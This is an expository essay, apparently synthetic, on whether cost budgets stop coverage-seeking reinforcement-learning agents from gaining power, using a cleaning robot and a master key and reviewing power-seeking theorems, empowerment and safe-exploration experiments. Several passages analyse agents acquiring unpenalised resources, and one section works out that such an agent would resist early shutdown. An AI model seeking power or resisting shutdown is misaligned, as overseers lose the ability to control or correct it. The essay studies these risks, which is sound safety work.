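# Whether cost constraints stop coverage-seeking agents from gaining power

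## Coverage drives, cost constraints and measures of power

A coverage-seeking agent is a learning system that its designers reward for spreading its time over as many different situations as it can. To keep such an agent safe, they usually attach costs to a list of hazards and cap the total. For example, a cleaning robot's owners might reward it for seeing the whole building and penalize it for driving over wet floors, but not for picking up the master key. The penalty might also limit the robot's access to the building, or it might make the key more useful to the robot.

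### States, occupancy and coverage

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent acts, receives a score and adjusts its behaviour to raise the score. Researchers model the agent's surroundings as a *Markov decision process*. At every step the agent is in a *state*, which describes its situation. The robot's state consists of its position, its battery level and whether it holds the key. The agent then takes an *action*, such as moving north, and the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and the action. A *policy* is a rule that sets the probability of each action in each state.

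Any policy leads the agent to some states often and to others seldom. The *occupancy* of a policy, written d, records this: d(s) is the share of its time that an agent following the policy spends in state s. Researchers count time in two ways. Over a fixed run of T steps, d(s) is the chance of finding the agent in s, averaged over the T steps. Over an unlimited future they weight step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so that later steps count for less:

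d(s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s)

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one. The occupancy is an average over many runs. A robot that picks one of four rooms at random every morning and stays there all day has an occupancy spread over all four, although it visits only one each day.

*State entropy* turns the evenness of the occupancy into a number:

H(d) = −Σ d(s) log d(s)

State entropy is in bits when the logarithms are base 2. A robot that divides its time equally among four rooms has a state entropy of 2 bits. If it spends 97% of its time in one room and 1% in each of the others, the entropy drops to about 0.24 bits, and if it never leaves the first room, the entropy is zero.

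A *coverage drive* is a training objective that rewards an agent for visiting many different states evenly. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan, Kakade and colleagues, 2018) asked what an agent in an unknown environment could usefully learn before anyone gives it a reward signal, and proposed maximising H(d) as its goal. In each round, the algorithm estimates the occupancy so far, gives rarely visited states a higher reward (roughly −log₂ d(s)), trains a new policy on that reward, and adds the policy to a growing mixture. A state that takes up 1% of the agent's time earns about 6.6 in one round, compared with 2 for a state that takes up 25%. A state's reward therefore shrinks as the agent returns to it, so no state has a lasting value of its own.

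Researchers want such an agent because its exploration should help later, when someone reveals a task. Hazan and colleagues gave this as a possible benefit. Mutti, Pratissoli and Restelli (2021), in *Task-Agnostic Exploration via Policy Gradient of a Non-Parametric State Entropy Estimate*, made a stronger argument. They argued that if nobody knows which state the later task will require the agent to reach, even coverage is the starting point with the smallest worst-case loss, and that it also finds rewards a less thorough agent would miss. In their experiments, a simulated humanoid with no task learned to crawl and stand up, and a standard learning algorithm did much better on hard control tasks when it started from the exploring policy. The objective is still in use. *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (Adamczyk, Kamoski and Rahul V., 2026) presents a way to compute a high-entropy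 policy without the repeated trial runs that earlier methods needed, and tests it in small deterministic grid worlds.

The designer decides what counts as a different state. For a simulated four-legged robot whose full state has 29 dimensions, Mutti and colleagues maximised entropy over only seven of them, the position and orientation of the body. An agent with that objective gains nothing directly from new arrangements of its legs. Similarly, if the designer leaves the key out of the state description, the cleaning robot gets no credit for holding it and gains from it only through the rooms it opens.

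### The budget and its price

An agent that covers everything evenly covers the hazards evenly too. Mutti and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming environments without dangerous states. Yang and Spaan (2023), in *CEM*, took it up and wrote the goal as a *constrained Markov decision process*, which adds two things to the ordinary kind. The first is a *cost function* c, which attaches a number to each state and action that the designer wants to limit. The other is a *budget*, the most cost that the agent may run up. The problem is then:

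maximise H(d) subject to E[c(s₁, a₁) + … + c(s_T, a_T)] ≤ budget

In their experiments c equals 1 when an unsafe interaction happens and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts unsafe steps and the constraint limits the share of time the agent may spend on them. The budget can also be a physical quantity, such as the battery capacity of an electric vehicle in Yang and Spaan's example. This is also why they add up actual costs over a finite run without discounting later ones.

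The E stands for an expected value, so the cap applies to the average over many runs, and a single run may exceed it. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) sets a tighter limit by capping the probability that a run exceeds its budget.

Training algorithms usually replace a hard cap on cost with a penalty. The agent maximises its state entropy minus the amount by which its cost exceeds the budget, multiplied by a weight called the *Lagrange multiplier*. After each batch of runs, the algorithm compares the measured cost with the budget. If the cost is over budget, the algorithm raises the multiplier, which makes hazards less attractive in the next batch. If the cost is under budget, it lowers the multiplier, though never below zero. Once this process settles, either the agent's cost equals the budget or the multiplier is zero because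 the cap did not restrict the agent. The settled multiplier measures how much entropy the agent would gain per unit of extra budget, for a small increase.

A designer could use a fixed penalty in the reward instead of a budget, but would then have to guess in advance how much exploration one wet floor is worth. With a budget, the designer sets the tolerable amount of hazard, and training determines how heavily to weigh it against exploration.

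*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) uses the same rule for adjusting the multiplier but combines it with *policy entropy*, which measures how random the agent's choice of action is within each state. The question about the master key concerns state entropy instead. A robot that turns left or right at random in one corner has high policy entropy but low state entropy, because it sees almost nothing of the building. Yang and Spaan compared their own method with one that maximised policy entropy under a safety constraint, with and without an added exploration bonus. Both versions kept within the safety limit, but in three of the five environments neither made real progress on state entropy.

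In practice the multiplier can swing. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, trained a multiplier-based method on a grid world, and it oscillated around the cost limit. About 65% of the policies saved late in training met the constraint to within a tolerance of 0.1. With their own method, which puts a fixed penalty on the square of the excess cost, 97% did. Better methods of this sort keep an agent within its limit. The key is a problem even for an agent that always stays within the limit, because the penalty on a state is the multiplier times the state's cost, so a state with zero cost has no penalty however large the multiplier.

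### Three measures of power

The more outcomes an agent can bring about, whether through resources, access or influence, the more power it has. Researchers have measured power in several ways, three of which matter for the argument.

The simplest measure of power is the size of the *reachable set*, the states the agent can still get to from its current one. It counts each of these states equally, even those the agent could reach only by luck.

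*Empowerment* corrects for luck. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to what its sensors register afterwards, that is, the most information that the actions can carry about the states that follow:

empowerment(s) = max over p(a) of [H(S′) − H(S′ | A)]

The first term is the entropy of the next state S′, and the second is the entropy that remains once the agent's action A is known. Variety the agent does not control appears in both terms and cancels. In a deterministic world the second term is zero, and empowerment reduces to the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach with its available actions.

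The third measure brings in goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, draw a reward function R at random, work out the best value V\*(s) that an agent starting in s could achieve under it, and average over many draws:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect, and the fraction in front converts the discounted total into an average per step.

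A robot in a building with four rooms illustrates how the three differ. Each morning the robot starts in the corridor, makes one choice, ends up in a room and stays there for the rest of a long day. A goal gives each room a value, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The robot's options differ across four mornings. On the first, two rooms are open and two are locked. On the second, the robot has a master key and can enter any room. On the third, it has to take a lift with two buttons. The left button takes it to one of the two left-hand rooms at random, and the right button takes it to one of the two right-hand rooms at random. On the fourth, the lift is broken and takes the robot to a random room whichever button it presses.

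| Morning | Rooms it may end up in | Empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two open doors, no key | 2 | 1 bit | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 |
| Master key | 4 | 2 bits | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| Lift with two buttons | 4 | 1 bit | 37/60 ≈ 0.62 |
| Broken lift | 4 | 0 bits | 1/2 = 0.50 |

The POWER column comes from simple averages. A single random value between 0 and 1 is 1/2 on average, the better of two is 2/3, and the best of four is 4/5. In the working lift, each button is worth the average of two rooms, and the better of two such averages is 37/60 on average. By room count, both lifts are as good as the master key. Empowerment ranks the working lift level with the two open doors, because each offers one reliable choice between two options. POWER ranks the doors higher, because a robot that can walk into exactly the room it needs does better on most goals than one that can only choose a side of the building.

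These differences also appear outside toy buildings. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares empowerment with a measure of how likely a person is to attain each of a range of goals. It constructs cases where an interface with wide influence over things irrelevant to any goal has more empowerment than one that lets the person attain every goal. For the robot, a room with a thousand light switches and no exit would be such a case. In the paper's simulations of random environments, the two measures correlated but were "far from interchangeable", and they agreed on the best state about half the time.

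Turner and colleagues point out that POWER also has a weakness, because it depends on which goals go into the average. If every goal placed all its value on one sealed room, that room would have the highest POWER in the building. The master key raises all three measures, so the choice of measure matters only for resources such as a faster motor or a second robot, which may affect the reachable set and control differently.

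### Where an agent goes and where it could go

State entropy describes where an agent goes, while the three power measures describe what it could do from its current state. A robot that picks up the master key and then sits in the corridor all year has a lot of power but almost no coverage. An agent that maximised empowerment might do this because, as Salge and colleagues stress, empowerment concerns only how the agent could affect the world. An agent with a coverage drive would use the key to enter the rooms.

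One inequality ties the two together. An agent spends no time in states that it cannot reach, so its occupancy is zero outside the reachable set, and a distribution over n states has an entropy of at most log n, which it attains only when it is perfectly even. So:

H(d) ≤ log |reachable set|

where the reachable set is the one from the agent's starting state. In the small building, with the corridor included, the ceiling is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits without the key and log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits with it. The robot soon leaves the corridor, so the best it can do over a long day is close to 1 bit without the key and 2 bits with it.

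An observer can also use the inequality to infer a minimum number of reachable states from measured state entropy. If the entropy is 2 bits, the agent can reach at least four states. Low entropy doesn't show that the agent can reach few states, because it may have stayed put despite having many within reach. High coverage doesn't establish control either. A robot that rides the broken lift every morning covers four rooms evenly and scores close to 2 bits, but its empowerment is zero. A coverage drive therefore gives an agent a direct reason to expand what it can reach, and a reason to gain control only where that lets it reach more.

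Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, measured state entropy and empowerment in adults, children and AI agents playing Crafter, a game much like Minecraft. State entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising steadily. Part of that steady rise is probably due to the method, because the researchers estimated empowerment from each player's own record of actions and results and treated untried actions as uninformative, so the score also rises as the record grows. Even so, players whose coverage had nearly stopped growing were still learning to influence the game predictably, as the definitions of the two measures would lead one to expect.

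### The argument under test

The worry about the master key can now be put as an argument with four premises.

1. A coverage drive gains from power. An agent with more resources, access or influence can reach a higher state entropy than the same agent without them.
2. Cost functions charge for listed hazards and not for gaining power.
3. A constraint redirects the drive and does not weaken it. The time that the agent may no longer spend on hazards goes to states that the cost function leaves free.
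4. Some unpriced route to power remains: at least one way of gaining power carries no cost, and the agent can find it.

Conclusion: the constraint does not stop the agent's power from growing.

In the robot's case, the argument depends on four details: the key opens new rooms, the owners fine only wet floors, the robot can still score by seeing other places while keeping off the wet kitchen floor, and the key hangs in a dry corridor. If any one of these details changes, the argument fails for that building. The key might open only a broom cupboard that the robot has already seen from the doorway. The owners might add the key to the list of fines. Training with fines for wet floors might accidentally make the robot reluctant to enter any unfamiliar room. Or the only way to the key might cross the wet floor.

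The premises need different kinds of evidence. The first is mostly mathematical and is related to theorems by Turner and colleagues, who proved that in many environments most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Their result does not carry over directly, because a coverage drive is not a fixed reward function. The second concerns what designers actually write into their cost functions. The third can be settled by calculation for an ideal optimiser, but only by experiment for a trained agent. The fourth depends on the environment and on how capable the agent is at searching it.

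The conclusion also doesn't show that the constraint pushes the robot towards the key, because the robot might have taken the key without the fine. That would require showing that the key adds more to the robot's score when wet floors carry a fine than when they don't.

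## When resources and access help an agent cover more states

A coverage drive gives the cleaning robot a reason to fetch the master key only if the key adds to the states that the robot can visit. Suppose that ten rooms are open and the key opens fifty more. Without the key, the robot does best by spending a tenth of its time in each open room, which gives a state entropy of ln 10 ≈ 2.30. With the key, the ceiling rises to ln 60 ≈ 4.09. (These are natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.)

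Fetching the key takes time. Suppose the key is so far away that the robot spends four fifths of its time among the ten old rooms and has only a fifth left for the fifty new ones. Each old room then gets 8% of its time and each new room 0.4%, and the entropy is:

H = −10 × 0.08 ln 0.08 − 50 × 0.004 ln 0.004 ≈ 2.02 + 1.10 ≈ 3.12

That is still well above 2.30, the best the robot could do without the key, because time adds more entropy in a state the robot rarely visits. If the robot moves a little time from a room with share d₁ to a room with share d₂, its entropy rises by roughly that amount of time multiplied by ln(d₁/d₂). The value of each unit of time in a state depends on −log d(s), which grows without limit as d(s) goes to 0. The first moments in a new room therefore add more entropy than the same amount of time anywhere else, and the gain per unit of time falls as the robot spends more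 time in the new rooms.

| Share of time in the 50 new rooms | State entropy | Average gain per percentage point of time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.30 | – |
| 0.1% | 2.31 | 0.095 |
| 1% | 2.37 | 0.072 |
| 20% | 3.12 | 0.041 |
| 83.3% | 4.09 | 0.022 |

In the last row all sixty rooms get equal time, and moving still more time to the new ones would lower the entropy.

The robot could spend 60% of all its time queuing for the key in the porter's lodge, one of the ten old rooms, and still match the entropy it would get without the key, as long as it spread the other 40% evenly over the remaining 59 rooms. Distance matters more when later steps count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99, a key 160 steps away leaves a fifth of the total weight for everything afterwards, as in the example. A key 1,000 steps away leaves about 0.00004 of it, and fetching the key adds only about 0.0005 nats. An ideal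 optimiser would still fetch it, but a trained agent has to estimate its entropy from a limited number of runs and would probably never detect a difference that small.

When travel time is negligible, the gain is ln(1 + new states / old states). Adding fifty rooms to ten gains 1.79, adding another fifty gains 0.61, and adding a single room to ten gains 0.10. The same formula applies to a bigger battery that brings a distant wing within range, or a caretaker who opens doors whenever the robot beeps. Resources, access and influence are valuable to a coverage seeker only through the states they add, and each further addition of the same size is worth less than the one before.

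### What the state description records

How many states the key adds depends on what the designer counts as a state. If the designer records whether the robot holds the key, being in the kitchen with the key is a different state from being there without it. A key that opens nothing would then double the ten states to twenty and raise the ceiling by ln 2 ≈ 0.69. With a key to fifty rooms, there would be seventy states, ten without the key and sixty with it, and the ceiling would be ln 70 ≈ 4.25. To reach that ceiling, the robot would have to spend a seventh of its time without the key.

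An agent scored on position alone gains from a spare battery only if the battery helps it reach places such as the far wing. If the designer also included the number of batteries it holds in the state, each extra battery would put the agent in a new state, so it would gain from hoarding them. It would also gain from giving them away again, because covering states evenly means spending time at every count from zero upwards.

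The state description can also make the key almost worthless. Lidayan and colleagues mention that agents rewarded for novelty sometimes fixate on sources of random noise. Suppose one of the ten open rooms has a screen that shows one of 1,000 pictures at random, and the state description includes the picture. The robot then has 1,009 states without the key and 1,059 with it, so the key adds 0.05 nats instead of 1.79. The robot could get nearly all the available entropy by sitting in front of the screen.

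### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The theorems of Turner and colleagues concern agents with a fixed reward function. Suppose a robot cares only about its average reward over an unlimited future, and its goal gives each of the sixty rooms some value. The robot will go to the best room it can enter and stay there. If one of the ten old rooms is best, swapping the values of the ten old rooms with those of ten new ones produces a goal for which a new room is best, so the robot needs the key. Every goal that makes the key useless therefore has a counterpart that makes it necessary. The reverse is not true, because the other forty new rooms are not part of the swap. If the values are independent draws from one distribution, each room is equally likely to be the best, so fetching the key is optimal for five goals out of six, because fifty of the sixty rooms are new.

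Turner and colleagues prove the general version of this argument for optimal policies in finite environments. They show that, for a patient agent, most reward functions favour the larger of two sets of long-run behaviours, provided that the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one under some exchange of states and that neither set overlaps with the remaining options. "Most" here means at least half of the ways of reassigning the same rewards to different states. Turner and colleagues note that this doesn't predict which rewards designers will write.

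For an agent that discounts the future, the copy must also match in timing, and a long walk to the key would break the match. Turner and colleagues describe these symmetries as hard to satisfy and add that irregular randomness in an environment can break even the version for patient agents. They also construct an environment in which gaining power is a detour for most goals.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends the results beyond optimal agents to a wide range of "parametrically retargetable" decision procedures, roughly those that a designer can redirect by changing their parameters. The share of parameter settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the amount of power at stake.

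The original theorems don't apply to a coverage drive because no fixed reward function reproduces it. With fixed rewards, the robot's average reward is the average of the rooms' values, weighted by the share of time spent in each, so staying in the best room is always at least as good as splitting time between rooms. Turner and colleagues point out that if an agent can stay in either of two states, alternating between them is never the only optimal behaviour for a fixed reward function, and their theorems exclude such behaviour. But for a coverage seeker with two rooms, dividing its time between them is the only optimal behaviour.

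The exchange argument also works for entropy, and it is simpler there. Entropy depends only on how even the shares are, so renaming the rooms doesn't change it. Suppose the occupancies the robot can achieve if it fetches the key include a renamed copy of all those it can achieve if it doesn't, allowing random choices in both cases. Then fetching the key can't lower the highest entropy the robot can achieve, and it raises it if the extra occupancies include one more even than any it can achieve without the key. Turner and colleagues need the word "most" because they consider many possible goals. A coverage drive is a single known objective, so the conclusion holds without that qualifier wherever the copy exists. Where the walk to the key breaks the copy, the calculation with a fifth of the time gives the answer directly.

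### More control over the same rooms

Philosophers have questioned whether theorems of this kind show much about power in general. Gallow argued in 2024 that some goals are useful for almost any purpose but that power is not among them, and Thorstad argued that the formal results don't support the claims based on them. Tarsney (2025) wrote *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* partly in reply to them. He dropped the assumptions of reinforcement learning and considered any agent that maximises expected utility in a finite tree of choices and chance events. In this setting an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of *lotteries*, or probability distributions over outcomes. Tarsney then asked what an agent would choose if its utilities came from a random process that favoured no outcome over another.

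If one option offers every lottery that another offers and some more, a coverage-seeking agent is more likely to choose the first. If the larger set of lotteries surrounds the smaller one, the agent chooses it with probability one and will accept some risk to get it.

A coverage seeker doesn't always benefit from more power. Suppose a lift without buttons takes a robot to one of ten rooms at random, and an engineer offers to install buttons. The robot could then choose any probability distribution over the ten rooms, which Tarsney calls absolute power. A robot with a randomly drawn goal would almost certainly want the buttons. If the room values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the buttons raise its expected value from 0.50 to about 0.91. A robot with a coverage drive gains nothing from them, because the random lift already spreads its time evenly across the rooms, so its entropy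 is ln 10 with or without buttons.

So premise 1 is false when power only improves the agent's control over states it already covers, unless the agent needs that control to spread its time evenly among them. For example, a robot whose lift went to the basement nine times out of ten would need to control the buttons to divide its time evenly among the floors. Premise 1 also holds when power adds states.

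Tarsney's main negative result is that no complete ranking of options by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown. For example, suppose an agent faces ten possible outcomes and has two options. The first lets it rule out one outcome of its choice and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/4 and leaves the others at 1/12 each. An agent that dreads one outcome and is equally happy with the rest gets an expected utility of 1 from the first option and 11/12 from the second. An agent that wants only one outcome gets 1/9 from the first and 1/4 from the second, so which option counts as more powerful depends on the agent's goal.

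This matters less for a coverage seeker, whose objective is known. By varying its choice at random from run to run, it can make all ten outcomes equally likely under either option, so it is indifferent between them. Tarsney concludes that there is some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but that the idea works best for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. It may predict little in a world of many competing parties, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options. The number of states that power opens is a better guide to a coverage seeker's behaviour than the degree of control it gives.

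### Visiting power and keeping it

A patient agent whose fixed reward is highest in the control room goes there and stays, but a coverage seeker leaves because its reward for being there shrinks as its share of time there grows. If the control room has a switch that permanently unlocks fifty doors, the coverage seeker uses the switch once and afterwards spends a sixtieth of its time there, the same as in every other room.

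The robot's departure from the control room is less reassuring than it may sound, because the doors stay open. The robot can also carry a key wherever it goes, and keeping the key doesn't reduce its coverage if the state description ignores the key. If the doors lock behind the robot, it will need the key for five sixths of its time. A coverage seeker gives up power when that power is tied to a place it has already seen enough of, or when spending time without the power increases coverage under the state description, as in the example with seventy states.

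Turner and colleagues show that patient agents with fixed goals tend to avoid being switched off, since an agent that is off can reach no other state. Whether a coverage seeker avoids shutdown depends on how the designer treats the off state. Suppose it counts as a sixty-first state, time spent off counts towards the occupancy, and the discount factor is again 0.99. If its owner switches the robot off at step 50, about 60% of the total weight falls on the off state. Even if the robot spread the other 40% evenly over sixty rooms, its entropy would be about 2.29, far below the 4.09 it could reach by staying on. The robot therefore has a strong reason to avoid early shutdown, but its best plan is to switch itself off at about step 409, when the remaining weight is one part in 61, because then the off state gets the same share as each room. If the designer left the off state out of the description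 and stopped counting time at shutdown, the robot would have no reason to switch itself off just to visit that state.

*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) finds a similar dependence in a related objective, the maximum occupancy principle, which rewards an agent at every step for choosing unlikely actions and reaching unlikely next states. Researchers had presented such agents as showing goal-directed behaviour without any goal, since they avoid death in order to keep moving. Kiefer argues that the agents seek control only to stay alive, and that they do so because the experiments model death as a state in which nothing ever varies again. In a physically realistic model, death would dissolve the boundary between the agent and its surroundings and increase entropy, so it should attract such an agent. Kiefer also notes that the main experiments rewarded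 only varied actions, not varied next states, so they provide little evidence about coverage.

Kiefer argues more broadly that several theories of motivation maximise entropy under different constraints. For empowerment, the constraint is the agent's control over the outcome. The maximum occupancy principle lacks this constraint, but it approximates empowerment when the variety of next states is given a negative weight.

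Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, make the stronger claim that power-seeking can come directly from curiosity and empowerment, without any further reward that the power would help to secure. They study AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that weighs every computable environment and plans optimally across them, and Self-AIXI, a version that learns by predicting its own actions. They imagine an agent choosing between two regions with the same short-term reward, one where it can do many things and one where it can do few. They argue that an agent that cares only about reward might be indifferent, while one that seeks empowerment prefers the region where it can do more.

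Resources and access help an agent that maximises empowerment cover more states, almost by definition. "Universal AI Maximizes Variational Empowerment" makes a weaker argument that AIXI is such an agent. It interprets the shrinking gap between Self-AIXI's policy and the optimal policy as growth in *variational empowerment*, an estimate that can never exceed true empowerment. When the gap closes, the estimate reaches the true value, but this doesn't show that the agent moves to states where true empowerment is high. The paper reports no experiments.

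### Novelty-driven agents in Crafter

Experiments are needed to show whether a trained agent discovers the value of resources, and the early ones rewarded agents only for novelty. Turner and colleagues, citing a 2019 paper by Burda and colleagues, give the example of Atari games, where avoiding death helps an agent satisfy its curiosity as well as finish the game.

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced the Minecraft-like game Crafter and tested two novelty-driven agents in it. Resources open up new states in Crafter because a player needs wood to build a table, a table to make a wooden pickaxe, and a pickaxe to collect stone. Players also have to eat, drink and rest, or they lose health and die. The first agent, RND, earned reward when a network failed to predict the output of a second, fixed random network on the current image, which happens mostly with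 unfamiliar images. The second, Plan2Explore, learned a model of the game and planned towards states from which it expected to learn most. Hafner trained each agent for one million steps in ten runs and compared them with an agent that acted at random. The table gives the share of training episodes in which each agent did each thing at least once.

| Achievement | Random | RND | Plan2Explore |
|---|---|---|---|
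| Drink water | 9.3% | 52.1% | 48.7% |
| Eat a cow | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Wake up after sleeping | 93.6% | 7.8% | 47.8% |
| Collect wood | 24.4% | 49.6% | 46.8% |
| Place a table | 4.4% | 16.7% | 16.3% |
| Make a wooden pickaxe | 0.3% | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| Collect stone | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.5% |

The novelty-driven agents, RND and Plan2Explore, gathered wood about twice as often as the random agent and made pickaxes roughly ten times as often, although only in about 3% of episodes. Neither ever collected iron. There is little evidence that they learned to stay alive. Hafner describes Plan2Explore as foraging for food and defeating monsters to survive longer, but it ate a cow in 0.7% of episodes, compared with 0.4% for the random agent. Both agents drank far more often than the random agent, perhaps only because they walked up to more lakes, and both completed a sleep much less often. These results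 show that novelty alone can lead an agent a few steps up a chain of resources. They don't show how far it could lead one, because RND dates from 2018 and Plan2Explore from 2020, and Hafner trained both only briefly.

Neither agent maximised state entropy, but the Crafter study by Lidayan and colleagues included one trained to do so, alongside 24 adults and 26 children aged eight and over. The people played for up to 20 minutes. They learned what each button did but were given no goal and shown no score. The researchers trained three kinds of agent, 13 of each, for one million steps. APT earned reward for an estimate of state entropy, NovelD for crossing from familiar into unfamiliar territory, and the third agent for unlocking the game's achievements and keeping its health up. A random agent served as a baseline.

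To compare all the players, the researchers defined a state by what the player was facing, what was in the inventory, and whether the player's health or supplies had just gone up. They left out the player's position and the steps that consisted only of walking. Under this definition, a player who picks up wood has entered a new state, so gathering resources in itself increases measured coverage.

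Adults had the highest entropy and empowerment. Children matched or exceeded the agents on entropy, but NovelD and the achievement agent had higher empowerment than the children. The agents needed over a hundred times as many steps as the people to reach similar exploration scores. Players with high entropy also tended to have high empowerment. Because entropy levelled off while empowerment kept rising, the researchers suggest that entropy may be the better guide early in exploration and empowerment later. This also matters for premise 1, because an agent rewarded only for entropy has little left to gain once entropy levels off, even if it could still learn to control much more.

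APT, the agent with the coverage drive, scored lower than the other trained agents on all three information measures the researchers computed, including entropy. One likely reason is that APT maximised entropy over a different description from the one the researchers used. APT used an abstract representation of its input, most of which was a map of the surrounding terrain, with the inventory as a small part. The researchers' description ignored the map and gave the inventory a large role. An agent could therefore earn plenty of APT's reward by walking to varied landscapes while gaining little on the researchers' measure. If this is the reason, APT's coverage drive passed up resources because its own description gave them little weight. APT may instead have learned badly, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

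The correlation between entropy and empowerment is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the method that makes empowerment rise with the length of a player's record also creates part of the correlation. The researchers summed empowerment over all states, and states the player never entered added nothing. A player who covers more states therefore has more terms in the total, whatever the player has learned to control. An action the player tried only once looks perfectly reliable because it has only one recorded result, even if that result was luck.

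The achievement scores, which rose with both entropy and empowerment among the human players, seem more independent but still overlap with coverage. Making a pickaxe, for example, unlocks an achievement and also adds a new item to the inventory, which counts as a new state. To find out whether coverage drives an agent towards tools, a researcher would have to score the agent's coverage on a state description that excludes tools, then compare a game in which tools open new territory with one in which they don't.

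## What cost functions in safe exploration charge for

The cleaning robot's owners could charge it for entering a hazard, by fining it for every step on a wet floor. They could charge it for using up a resource, by counting the battery power it draws against a daily allowance. They could also charge it for acquiring a resource or access, by fining it for taking the master key. Premise 2 holds for owners who never charge for acquisition. Researchers who have combined coverage drives with cost constraints have almost never charged for acquisition, although most of their test environments contain nothing to acquire.

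### Charges for hazards

CEM, the algorithm with which Yang and Spaan maximise state entropy under a cost budget, updates the Lagrange multiplier after each batch of runs. They call the multiplier the *safety weight*, and the update is:

new weight = max(0, old weight + step size × (average cost − budget))

With a budget of 25 unsafe steps and a step size of 0.01, an average of 65 unsafe steps raises the weight by 0.4. If the next batch averages 15, the weight falls by 0.1. The algorithm then improves the policy, stopping when the occupancy has moved a set distance from the old one, because runs under one policy are a poor guide to a very different policy.

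A robot that moves continuously almost never returns to exactly the same position, so CEM can't count visits. It estimates entropy from the distance between each recorded state and its k-th nearest neighbour among the recorded states. A large distance means that the agent seldom visits that area. Undiscounted cost totals over long runs are too noisy for updating the policy, so CEM updates it with discounted costs and uses the undiscounted totals only to adjust the safety weight. Yang and Spaan argue that this leaves the solution essentially unchanged when runs are much longer than the discount horizon.

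They tested CEM in five environments, with ten runs in each.

| Environment | What the agent controls | What costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| BasicNav | its position on a flat map | entering a hazard in the centre |
| MountainCar | a car in a valley | each step too far to the left |
| CartPole | a cart with a pole hinged to it | taking the cart outside a set region |
| PointGoal | a simple robot on a flat map | running into a vase or a hazard |
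| CarButton | a car-like robot on a flat map | pressing the wrong button, or running into moving obstacles or fixed hazards |

They compared CEM with MEPOL, the unconstrained method of Mutti and colleagues, and with the two safe methods that maximise policy entropy. MEPOL explored strongly in every environment but broke the safety limit. Heat maps of the final policies in the three simpler environments show its agent spreading over the forbidden areas as well as the safe ones. Only CEM both covered the safe areas and met the limit across the five environments.

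The table's last column lists only hazards. None of the five environments, as Yang and Spaan describe them, contains anything to pick up, unlock or win over. MountainCar comes closest. In the standard version, the engine is too weak to climb the right-hand slope directly, so the car has to back up the left-hand slope to gain speed. A limit on going left therefore restricts a source of energy, although the designers meant it as a safety rule. Yang and Spaan's agent still covered the safe area well, so it apparently had enough of a run-up.

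Wolf and colleagues charged for hazards too. Their grid world has four holes in the middle. A step in a hole costs 50, a step anywhere else costs −0.001, and the average must not exceed zero. If h is the share of time that the agent spends in holes, the limit is:

50h − 0.001(1 − h) ≤ 0

That gives h ≤ 0.00002, or about one step in 50,000. Under this nearly total ban, their agent reached an entropy only slightly below that of an unconstrained explorer. Their objective differs slightly from Yang and Spaan's because it maximises entropy over pairs of states and actions, which also rewards the agent for varying its actions.

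Wolf and colleagues' harder test, SafeCartpole, starts with the pole hanging straight down. The cart can move up to 2 units from the centre without incurring a cost, and beyond that the cost is proportional to the excess. To cover the states in which the pole points upwards, the agent must first swing it up, which takes room to accelerate. Over the last 500 rounds of training, 86% of the saved policies kept the pole up for more than 60 steps, and 97% satisfied the constraint to within 0.1. For the multiplier-based method used for comparison, the figures were 42% and 70%.

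The energy in a raised pole is the closest thing in these experiments to the master key. The cost function doesn't penalize it, it lets the agent reach the upper half of the pole's circle, and the agent seeks it because coverage requires it. Late in training, the agent learned to drive the cart to the edge of the cost-free region, because this let it raise the pole sooner and cover more. The penalty on position changed how the agent gained energy but didn't stop it. Unlike a key, a raised pole takes constant work to keep. Wolf and colleagues also tested a different sort of constraint, which limited how far the agent could stray from a reference policy.

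Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration*, gave teams of agents a bonus for varied observations. In their largest set of tests, six to ten simulated rovers had to observe points of interest, and a point counted only if three or four rovers, depending on the version, observed it together. A rover's bonus was one divided by the number of times it had already made a similar observation in that run, with more weight for valuable points. Each collision added to a rover's cost. The constrained teams scored about as well as unconstrained ones at half the cost, and the paper's claim that unsafe behaviour fell by up to 50% comes from this result.

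The observation bonus also kept teams from becoming too cautious. In one of three small games against an opponent, all the constrained methods did about equally well. In the other two, constrained agents that relied on policy entropy learned early on to stand still, because they rarely collided that way, and so failed the task. Agents with the observation bonus kept exploring and learned to cooperate and stay within the limit. In two further tests, each agent controlled some of the joints of a simulated ant or cheetah. The cost function penalized the ant for toppling over or getting too close to a wall, and the cheetah for getting too close to moving bombs.

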